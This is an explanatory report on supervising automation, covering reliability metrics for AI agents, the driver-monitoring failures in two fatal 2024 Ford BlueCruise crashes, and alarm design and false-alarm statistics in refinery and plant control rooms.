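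consistency = (1 ÷ *T*) × Σ (2*p* − 1)²

The sum runs over all tasks. A task that the agent always or never completes scores 1, one that it completes in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that it completes in three out of five scores 0.04. Two agents that each succeed in 60 per cent of runs can therefore have very different scores. If an agent always completes the same six tasks out of ten and never the other four, it scores 1, and its supervisor can learn to do those four by hand. If it completes every task three times in five, it scores 0.04, and its supervisor has to check everything. The published version of the paper corrects an error in how the preprint calculated this score, but consistency is still low for all 15 models, and smaller models often match or beat larger ones.

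The second formula measures *calibration*, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was, and sorted the *N* answers into groups with similar confidence. If a group contains *n* answers, then

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |success rate − average confidence|

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose an agent claims 90 per cent confidence on half its tasks and succeeds at 70 per cent of them, and claims 60 per cent on the rest and succeeds at exactly 60 per cent. Its calibration is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.9.

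A supervisor needs more than good calibration. An agent that reports 60 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds at 60 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores do not help identify which tasks it failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured *discrimination*, the chance that an agent gave higher confidence to a task it completed than to one it failed. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on a benchmark of simulated customer service, but not on one of open-ended research tasks, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

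Models are also inconsistent on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to answer all the variants correctly on every repeated try.

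Part of that gap is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with random errors, will be right four times in a row only 89 per cent of the time. The researchers also built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores do not reflect ordinary use.

Kelly and colleagues found, however, that 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. If a supervisor who used to catch 20 per cent of all errors learned this and caught 95 per cent of the visual ones, while still catching 20 per cent of the rest, the share of errors missed would fall from 80 per cent to about 25 per cent. The supervisor would have to check every answer about a picture, including the great majority that are right, so the benefit depends on how many pictures the job involves.

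## Keeping drivers attentive

Even a predictable failure can cause a crash if the driver isn't looking at the road. The driver of a partly automated car may have nothing to do for an hour on a motorway, so carmakers add cameras and alerts to keep the driver watching. Such a system was running during the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024, and it classed the driver as attentive in the last five seconds before each crash.

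### The two BlueCruise crashes

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. According to the NTSB, neither its driver nor the system braked or steered. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet (400 metres), or 12 seconds at that speed. Shortly before the crash, another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. The Ford's driver said he had been following directions to a charging station, and police saw no sign that he was drunk. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

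Eight days later, at 3.16 am, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius, and both men died. Again, neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked. The crash happened in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver had about twice the legal level of alcohol in her blood, and tests also found the active ingredient of cannabis. She was probably looking at a phone. A car ahead of her swerved round the Elantra, and the investigators could not tell how late the Elantra came into view. With a clear view, she would have had about five seconds to see it at her speed and nearly eight at the speed limit.

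Adaptive cruise control did not help in either crash because both cars were traveling above 65 mph, the speed at which it stops responding to stationary vehicles. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it acts only when the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence score of zero out of five. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stationary car at night at such speeds.

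From September 2029, a US rule will require emergency braking on most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that braking that met this standard could have cut the impact speed in the San Antonio crash to about 39 mph, which would have reduced the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

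### Ford's response

Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reported that Ford stressed the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". In a fuller version of the statement, carried by ArcaMax, Ford called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". For the San Antonio crash, that is true only if it refers to drinking by the driver of the car that the Ford hit.

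The lack of defects is a weak defence, since the cruise control ignored the stationary cars by design.

Ford also knew before the launch that some people would struggle. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 about some drivers misunderstanding features, not watching the road or ignoring warnings to take over. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that 80 per cent of participants in an early trial, which used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, missed important warnings when the system disengaged. A quarter assumed that the car could still steer itself if the lane markings disappeared.

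Ford says it then improved the displays and the wording of the alerts, and that it has found no sign of confusion since the launch. It also says its system is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", but whether they do so while using the system is in doubt.

The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. The evidence is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver had driven the car more than 11,000 miles, understood BlueCruise and kept looking away while it was on. In Philadelphia, alcohol, speed and a phone could explain the crash without any automation, and investigators could not establish how well the driver knew the system. The two cases clearly show what BlueCruise's monitoring missed, but they cannot show how much danger the system added, because people also crash ordinary cars while drunk or reading a map.

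### How a driver monitoring system works

The Mach-E's software uses the camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking from the position of the eyes and head. It assigns the estimate to a *gaze zone*, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central touchscreen, a side window or the footwell. The software counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze zone is the windscreen. The estimate can be wrong by about 4 degrees, or 7 centimetres at the lower edge of the windscreen zone.

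A timer starts when the driver's gaze leaves the windscreen. After five seconds the alerts begin, and they escalate until the driver looks up:

1. A message appears in the instrument panel. A chime comes with it, unless the driver is looking at the panel, in which case the chime follows three seconds later.
2. The sound becomes continuous, and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
3. The car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

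This system detects distraction but not drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate drowsiness detector, but it works by detecting erratic steering, so it is unavailable when the automation is steering and the driver has the least to do.

An older method uses a torque sensor, which detects the slight twist that a hand applies to the steering wheel. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the first warning comes after 15 seconds without any twist. The sensor cannot detect where the driver is looking, and Koopman notes that drivers have fooled such sensors with purpose-made devices and everyday objects. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes but detected the driver's hand on the wheel for only 25 seconds in total. In the Volvo test-track experiments, even actually holding the wheel did not detectably help drivers avoid the obstacle.

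The NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor an improvement on torque sensing alone. The driver's gaze, which the camera tracks, is a much closer measure of attention than steering torque, but the camera's usefulness depends on the rules for when gaze triggers an alert.

### One second in five on the road

The San Antonio car recorded its driver's gaze five times a second for the last five seconds. The table shows what Ford's timer would have read at the end of each glance, counting from the start of the recording, and the total time he spent looking away.

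| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Ford's timer | Total time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Touchscreen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Touchscreen | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Touchscreen | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 s |

A single reading of 0.2 seconds on the windscreen was enough to reset Ford's timer, so it never came near five seconds. None of the recorded looks at the touchscreen exceeded the two-second maximum in US guidelines for in-car displays. The overall pattern was still dangerous, because the driver spent only one second in five looking at the road.

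The driver's glances at the road were too short to be much use. When he looked up 3.6 seconds before impact, the Honda was about 120 metres away, and its image grew by only about an eighth during that glance, which gave him little evidence at night of whether the car was moving. That glance was also practically his last chance to stop, because hard braking from that speed takes about 70 metres.

People also tend to miss hazards they don't expect. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, half the clips contained a hazard, and people could recognise most of the hazards from less than half a second of film. In another, only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57 per cent of the hazards. Hazards are also rare on a quiet motorway, so a driver there is much more like the people in the second study.

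Ford's system had alerted this driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres away and in plain view, and he had almost six seconds to start braking hard. The alert must have made him look up briefly, because looking up is what ends it, but three seconds later he was looking at the touchscreen.

### Testing a stricter rule

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. This table lists those from its 2025 protocol, which is newer than the two cars.

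| | Ford's system in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | Limit of 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held on the steering wheel | Not detected at the top of the wheel | Detection required at 9 to 11 and 1 to 3 o'clock |

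The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, over Euro NCAP's limit of ten. The estimate adds the four seconds just before impact to the two long looks away that set off the alerts, each lasting five to eight seconds. But most of the first look came more than 30 seconds before impact. Without that part, the known total is 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the limit.

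Whether the rule would have produced an alert in time depends on what he did between the two long looks. If he never watched the road for two full seconds, and long looks count towards the total, he would have reached the limit between 14 and 8 seconds before impact. But the car kept no detailed record of his gaze between the first alert and the start of the second long look, a gap of at least 13 seconds. If he watched the road for two seconds during that gap, the count would have restarted, and he might have reached the limit only in the last few seconds or not at all.

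The three-second rule would more certainly have made a difference, because it would have produced an alert two to five seconds before the second chime, giving him more time to notice the Honda. The two-second reset could also have made a difference, since none of his glances in the last five seconds would have been long enough to clear an active alert.

An assessor can compare such rules by how much of the time a driver could look away without setting off an alert. Under Ford's rule, a driver who repeatedly looks away for five seconds and glances up for 0.2 can look away 96 per cent of the time. Under Euro NCAP's rules, a driver who repeatedly looks away for just under three seconds and watches the road for two can look away 59 per cent of the time. That is much better, but the driver is still supervising the car poorly. A stricter rule would alert that driver, but it would also give more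 alerts to people who are only checking their mirrors, and too many needless alerts may teach drivers to ignore them.

### The phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia, a running total would not have helped, because the system recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A photograph its camera took two seconds before impact shows her with both eyes open and facing forward. Her left hand is holding the lower edge of a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

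The camera films the driver's face from the steering column, so it cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. Someone reading a phone there is looking in nearly the same direction as someone watching the road. The NTSB tested this in November 2024 with a stationary Mach-E and a man sitting in the same position as the driver. When he looked at the phone, whether he held it upright or sideways, the system classed his gaze as on the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone, the system correctly classed his gaze as on the instruments.

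The driver received an alert 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds later the system recorded her eyes on the road. The NTSB thinks she probably held the phone where it would not set off further alerts. That is plausible, but one photograph cannot show her intention. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not access the data on the phone.

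To catch a driver using a phone held straight ahead, a system has to detect the phone or how the driver is holding it, as well as where the driver is looking. Euro NCAP's two ranges do not include 12 o'clock, straight in front of the driver, so an assessor should also test that position.

Predictable monitoring is less safe because drivers who know when it will fail can use that to avoid watching the road. Drivers therefore benefit more from knowing the limits of the steering and braking than from knowing the exact length of a timer.

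### What drivers do on real roads

Several research teams have put cameras in cars to record how people use Level 2 systems in ordinary driving. The findings, as reviewed by the NTSB, are fairly consistent. Ian Reagan and colleagues, in month-long field trials published in 2021 and 2025, found that drivers handled phones and in-car screens more when the automation was on. John Gaspar and Cher Carney, in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (2019), found that both the average and the longest glances away from the road grew longer with automation. Morando's team found the same among Autopilot users.

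Longer looks away from the road slow the driver's response afterwards. In a simulator study of ordinary driving by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after the driver looked up. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and collided more often.

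The 2025 trial by Reagan and colleagues is the most relevant to whether more capable automation is harder to supervise. It compared earlier and later systems from the same manufacturer. The later systems steered for longer without interruption, and their drivers spent considerably more time on other activities. These results, which come from real traffic rather than a laboratory, support the idea that attention declines as automation improves. But they do not show how many failures those drivers would have missed. Drivers may choose quiet moments to look away, and an interview study of Tesla owners suggests that some do. However, the San Antonio driver was also on a quiet road, where drivers least expect a stationary car.

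Drivers' beliefs also differ between systems. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed owners of cars from three manufacturers. In all three groups, owners said they were more likely to do other things with the system on, and thought this was safer than doing them while driving by hand. The share comfortable treating the car as self-driving ranged from 12 per cent for one manufacturer to 52 per cent for another. All these systems were Level 2, so the difference must come from something other than the level of automation, such as the design, the marketing or the kind of people who buy each car.

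In a later field study, *Finding Windows of Opportunity* (2025), Mueller and colleagues recorded how often drivers let go of the wheel while using a system that required them to hold it. On average, an initial warning came every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at motorway speed. Drivers who are warned that often have many chances to learn what silences the warning. They may come to nudge the wheel or glance quickly at the road without thinking, much as the plant operators wrote down readings without taking them in. Such drivers will do well if an assessor measures how quickly they respond to alerts, so it is better to measure how long they keep watching the road afterwards.

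### Designs that keep the driver involved

Monitoring tries to correct inattention after it has started. A designer can also give the driver a reason to stay involved.

Shared steering is one way to keep drivers attentive. A lane-centring motor normally resists the driver's hands until they push hard enough for it to give way. If the designer lowers that threshold, the driver can easily adjust the car's position without switching the system off. The motor also holds the lane less exactly, so the car wanders a little and the driver can feel it. Robert Fuchs and colleagues (2024) found that this improved drivers' engagement. The wandering is a frequent, harmless reminder that the system is imperfect, whereas very exact steering encourages people to stop checking.

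This is a case for deliberately giving up some capability, and it fits the constant-reliability experiment, in which people with a less steady machine caught more of its failures. But the wandering has to stay harmless, and a driver who finds it tiring may turn the system off. It also works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel, so a company that sells hands-free driving gives up most of the benefit. BlueCruise allows shared steering, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on it.

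A *lock-out* discourages inattention by refusing the feature to a driver who repeatedly fails to watch the road. Koopman wants monitoring to become "attention management", in which the car helps the driver stay alert, drives more cautiously when the driver is distracted, and stops safely if that fails. The order matters because a sudden lock-out hands control to someone who is not looking. A lock-out is also not enough for a drunk driver. If BlueCruise had only locked out the driver in Philadelphia, she would have been driving by hand at more than 70 mph. Koopman notes that some people seem to buy advanced Level 2 cars specifically to get home after drinking, so a system needs to detect impairment and prevent this use.

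Restricting a system to certain roads eliminates some hazards, such as cross traffic on motorways. The NTSB praised Ford for limiting hands-free mode to mapped motorways, because this does not rely on drivers to obey the manual. But both crashes happened on permitted roads, and motorways are also where a driver has the least to do. In Philadelphia, the restriction did not exclude a stretch of roadworks that had narrowed the lanes by a foot but left them wide enough for BlueCruise. The car's map still gave the old speed limit of 55 mph.

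Lower speeds give an inattentive driver more time to react and make automatic braking more likely to work. Ford sells a version of cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without this feature, or set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. In the Philadelphia roadworks, it would still have allowed 65 mph. The car was going faster than that, so the NTSB inferred that the feature was off. In hands-required mode, BlueCruise works at up to 113 mph, far above the speeds at which its emergency braking has been shown to work.

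Speed limits are probably the most dependable of these measures, because they help whether or not the driver responds as intended. Shared steering looks more promising for keeping drivers attentive, but it needs larger trials on real roads, with staged failures to test whether engaged drivers also catch more of them.

### Ratings, laws and recommendations

The IIHS began rating the safeguards in Level 2 systems in 2024. It tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat it. In the first round, the institute rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise. The magazine *Consumer Reports* has its own ratings, which differ from the institute's for some of the same cars. The NTSB says that both organisations rated BlueCruise favourably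 compared with other manufacturers' systems, but the IIHS rated most of those systems poor as well.

These ratings are voluntary, but the European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and is due to extend the requirement to all new cars in July 2026. The systems must monitor the driver's gaze during manual and partly automated driving. The United States has no equivalent requirement. NHTSA presented early results of its research on driver monitoring in November 2025 and says it has the expertise to write a standard. Congress also set a November 2024 deadline for a rule on technology to prevent drunk driving, but the regulator missed it and has given no date for a final rule.

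The NTSB can only recommend changes. In March 2026 it made these recommendations on attention and speed:

- NHTSA should require monitoring in all new Level 2 cars that adds up short looks away, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and gives alerts soon enough to keep looks away short.
- Ford should make the same changes to monitoring in its new vehicles, keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.
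- The US Department of Transportation should publish guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds and designs that keep drivers engaged.

The NTSB also asked for better crash reporting and data recording. It sent out the recommendations in April and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2026). Ford had already said it would take them "under serious consideration". Shepardson of Reuters reported that NHTSA would review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

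Drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with Ford's BlueCruise, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that in December 2026 Ford announced a second generation, which will drive from one motorway ramp to another and handle merges and interchanges while the driver supervises. If its drivers behave like those in the 2025 field trial, they will spend more time on things other than driving than drivers of the present version do. Ford should measure this before the launch, with alert rules at least as strict as Euro NCAP's.

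## Designing alarms for control rooms

A refinery operator may be responsible for hundreds of control loops spread over dozens of screens, and most of the readings stay normal for weeks. The operator therefore relies mainly on alarms, which sound a tone and flash a message when a measurement crosses its limit. Bainbridge thought that operators could not quickly find the right part of a large plant without alarms. For rare events that need a fast response, she even supported "alarms on alarms", though she warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse the operator.

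### Faults that a controller hides

An alarm on the wrong measurement can come very late. Suppose a cooler holds a liquid at 80°C while dirt builds up in its tubes. The controller compensates by gradually opening the cooling-water valve, from 40 per cent open to fully open over three weeks, and the displayed temperature stays at 80°C throughout. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb. If it climbs by one degree a minute, an alarm set at 90°C sounds ten minutes after the controller has lost control.

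A warning set at 85 per cent valve opening would have come about five days before the valve ran out of travel, so someone could have planned to clean the cooler instead of trying to control a rising temperature.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit. The staff shut that unit down but tried to keep running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels. The outlet valve of one of the cracker's vessels stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, then escaped through the relief valves towards the flare, which burns off unwanted gas.

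A drum in the flare line, meant to catch small amounts of liquid, overfilled, and its outlet pipe broke about five hours after the storm. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and the damage cost around £48 million.

In the last 11 minutes, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers call this an *alarm flood*. The refinery had given high priority to 87 per cent of the system's 2,040 alarms, so the operators could not use the priorities to decide where to look first.

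The screens were a bigger handicap. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that they gave no overview of the process. An operator could look at one part of the cracker at a time, but no display compared the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it. That comparison would have contradicted the valve reading, and the operators had hours to make it. An overview could have helped them all morning, while fewer alarms in the last 11 minutes might have come too late to help.

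Besides the alarms and displays, HSE blames poor maintenance, the attempt to keep the unit running, and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional institution, concludes that a high liquid level in such a drum should promptly trigger removal of the liquid, fast enough to prevent an overflow. With that protection, the refinery would have depended much less on two people picking one message out of 275.

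On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators took over two hours to stop the leak, by which time the reactor core was badly damaged. A designer can avoid this problem by displaying the valve's measured position, or better still the flow through it, instead of the command.

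### One real alarm in a hundred

Floods are rare, but false alarms can wear down an operator's trust every day. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks. An alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds falsely in only 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. A million checks then turn out like this:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
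| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The alarm sounds 10,098 times, and 99 of those alarms, about one in a hundred, are real. Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*. It is low because checks made when nothing is wrong far outnumber faults, so even a 1 per cent error rate produces many more false alarms than real ones.

If the system checks once a minute, the operator gets a false alarm about every 100 minutes and a real one about once a week. If each alarm takes three minutes to investigate, the operator spends about five hours investigating alarms for every real fault. Real and false alarms sound the same, and an operator who silences every alarm without looking will be right about 99 times in 100.

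A sensitive alarm can lose its benefit if frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore it. If the alarm catches nearly every fault but the operator acts on only half of its warnings, the operator will deal with about 50 per cent of faults. With a less sensitive alarm that catches 80 per cent of faults, but is right often enough that the operator acts on it 95 per cent of the time, the operator would deal with 76 per cent.

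Catching more faults hardly changes the positive predictive value. Even if the system caught all 100 faults, only one in 101 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall a hundredfold, to about one check in 10,000. Sounding the alarm only when two sensors both detect a fault can achieve this. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 98 per cent of faults and sounds falsely in 0.01 per cent of healthy checks, so about half of its alarms are real. But two sensors on the same pipe would fail together if it were blocked, so they would give much less protection than independent sensors.

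False alarms with a pattern are the easiest to remove. If a low-flow alarm sounds every time someone stops a certain pump, the designer can program the alarm to stay off while the pump is off. Until then, the operator will learn to ignore the alarm when the pump stops, which is safe only if no real fault ever occurs at the same time.

### False alarms or misses

Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases missed faults. Psychologists distinguish an operator's *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. Presumably, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

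In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the effects of false alarms and missed faults. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Faults occurred in half of the 80 test trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60 per cent of trials. One of these gave 32 false alarms and missed no faults, while the other missed 32 of the 40 faults and gave no false alarms.

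Students without an alarm scored 3.03 for distinguishing faults from normal running, compared with 2.61 for those whose alarm missed faults and 2.04 for those whose alarm sounded falsely. Only the false-alarm group did significantly worse than the group with no alarm. False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm. Even while it was silent, they steered less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they were still checking the gauge. With about eight students in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

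In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe concluded nearly the opposite, that some extra false alarms are justified. Their student pilots did a flying task while watching a display of nearby traffic, with an alert for possible collisions. When the researchers changed the alert from equal numbers of misses and false alarms to four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied with it less, but their accuracy and their flying both improved.

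The difference may come from how hard it was to check an alarm. The students had to do sums to read the gauge, while a pilot who waited a little could see more clearly whether two aircraft would collide. In a refinery, checking may mean sending someone out to look at a valve, which is closer to the students' situation. But a missed fault can destroy the plant, so for a dangerous fault it is better to keep the alarm sensitive and remove false alarms with a second sensor than to raise the limit until the alarm rarely sounds.

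The alarms most prone to false alerts were right 56 per cent of the time for the students and 72 per cent for the pilots, so neither experiment tested a system in which only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Wickens and Colcombe also tested an alert with an intermediate "maybe" level and found no overall benefit.

### The 70 per cent threshold

The rule of thumb that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than none comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007). They combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether people did better or worse with the aid than without it, and fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77 per cent.

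*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis for the FAA with stricter rules for including studies, and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. It put the threshold at 65 per cent, with a much wider interval of 39 to 72 per cent. All the negative effects in the data came from two studies by the same research group on similar tasks, and without them the analysis would have found no threshold.

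There were also clear exceptions. In one visual search experiment, an aid with 67 per cent reliability helped a great deal. In another, an aid improved performance even though fewer than one in four of its alerts was correct. People in both experiments had only the search to do, so checking the aid's advice did not take time from other work, as it usually would for a control-room operator.

The 70 per cent threshold is also a poor guide to alarms for rare faults, because every correct silence counts as a success. The alarm in the base-rate example is right in 99 per cent of checks, though 99 of its 100 alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.99 per cent. Rein and colleagues had this problem with an air traffic tool that predicts when aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted every harmless pair of aircraft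 as a correct silence, and below it when they counted none. They found no reliable link between performance and positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, but their studies included no value below 23 per cent. An assessor should therefore ask what share of alarms are real rather than rely on the overall percentage of correct checks.

### Building the alarm list

Two documents guide most alarm design in the process industries. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of equipment users. ISA-18.2 is a standard first published in 2009 by the International Society of Automation. Both start from the principle that an alarm signals that the operator needs to act. The steps below follow their approach, with invented examples.

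1. **Write down the action.** For each proposed alarm, record the likely cause, what will happen if nobody responds, and what the operator should do. IChemE draws the same lesson from Milford Haven. If there is nothing to do, the system can log the event without a sound. The warning about the dirty cooler should go to whoever plans maintenance, because it needs action within days.
2. **Check the time.** A tank's level rises by 0.5 percentage points a minute. The operator needs 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to find the cause and 7 for a colleague to walk to a valve and close it. The alarm must sound at least 15 minutes before the tank is full, at a level of 92.5 per cent or lower. If no setting leaves enough time, the plant needs an automatic shut-off.
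3. **Set the priority.** This should depend on how bad the consequence is and how soon it will come. Both documents suggest making about 5 per cent of alarms high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low.
4. **Limit the rate.** A few badly set alarms often produce much of the noise. A level hovering around a 90 per cent limit can set off the same alarm dozens of times an hour. If the alarm clears only when the level drops below 88 per cent, most of those repeats disappear.
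5. **Suppress the consequences.** When a compressor stops, low flow and low pressure downstream are inevitable. The system can report the stopped compressor and hide the alarms that follow from it. Engineers should test this logic against recordings of past upsets, because it can also hide a second, real fault. Operators need a list of what the system is hiding, and the alarms must come back when the compressor restarts.
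6. **Review the results.** Someone should count the alarms every month and after every upset, correct the worst offenders, and approve any change to a limit.

The main targets for one operator are these:

| Measure | Figure | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in normal running | About 1 in 10 minutes is very likely acceptable, and about 2 is the most an operator can manage | ISA-18.2 |
| Average rate in normal running | More than 1 a minute is very likely unacceptable | EEMUA 191 |
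| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, and more than 100 is excessive | EEMUA 191 |
| Time with more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes | Less than 1 per cent | ISA-18.2 |
| Share of all alarms from the 10 most frequent | 5 per cent at most | ISA-18.2 |
| Alarms left standing for more than a day | Fewer than 5 | ISA-18.2 |

If the two operators at Milford Haven had divided the alarms equally, each would still have had about 125 in ten minutes. According to EEMUA 191, operators are likely to stop using the alarm system at such rates.

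These figures are rules of thumb, and a plant can meet the averages and still overwhelm its operators with alarms in an emergency. One per cent of a year is 88 hours, so a plant could have 17 upsets as long as the one at Milford Haven, with alarms flooding in throughout, and stay within the ISA limit. An assessor should look at the worst ten minutes of each upset separately. A plant can also easily reduce its alarm count by deleting alarms that someone needed, so the assessor should ask for the written reason for each deletion.

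### Credit for the operator's response

Engineers often use *layer-of-protection analysis* to decide whether a plant is safe enough. They multiply how often something goes wrong by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. An operator responding to an alarm can count as one safeguard, usually with a failure probability of 0.1, which makes *p* 90 per cent in the accident-rate formula.

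Suppose a level controller fails once in ten years and would overfill a tank. An operator responds to a high-level alarm, and a separate automatic shut-off fails once in 100 demands:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The tank overflows once in 10,000 years on average. Without credit for the operator, the figure is once in 1,000 years.

Analysts should give that credit only under strict conditions:

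- The alarm does not share a sensor, or any other part that could fail, with the controller whose failure it reports or with another safeguard that the analysis counts.
- The alarm is clear, and someone who is always on duty will see or hear it.
- The response is simple, written down and practised.
- The operator has time to notice, decide, act and see the process respond. Companies often require at least ten minutes, which is still well short of the 30 minutes in the nuclear guide.
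- Somebody tests the alarm and the response, and keeps records.

If the controller failed because its level sensor stuck, an alarm on the same sensor will stay silent, so an analyst cannot count the operator's response as a safeguard. Two alarms also do not count as two safeguards when the same operator has to respond to both. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, does not allow analysts to claim a failure probability below 0.1 for an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system. EEMUA 191 advises against claiming a failure probability below 0.01 for any operator response, however simple.

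The usual failure probability of 0.1 assumes that the operator notices the alarm and believes it. If operators miss half of such alarms during an alarm flood, the tank overflows once in 2,000 years instead of once in 10,000. The figure is also a poor fit for an alarm that has been genuine only once in a hundred times, because few people would act promptly on it nine times out of ten. Before accepting the figure, an assessor should check how often the alarm has been false and how many others are likely to sound at the same time.

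### AI in the control room

Artificial intelligence could help with several of these problems, for example by finding the first fault in a flood of alarms or spotting the dirty cooler from its valve. It can also add alarms of its own. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice on both. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

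CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators, add to their mental load and lead to further errors. It tells plant owners to compare a system's false alarms with the base rate of real events, as in the calculation above. They also have to repeat the calculation, because a model can become less accurate when the plant changes how it operates.

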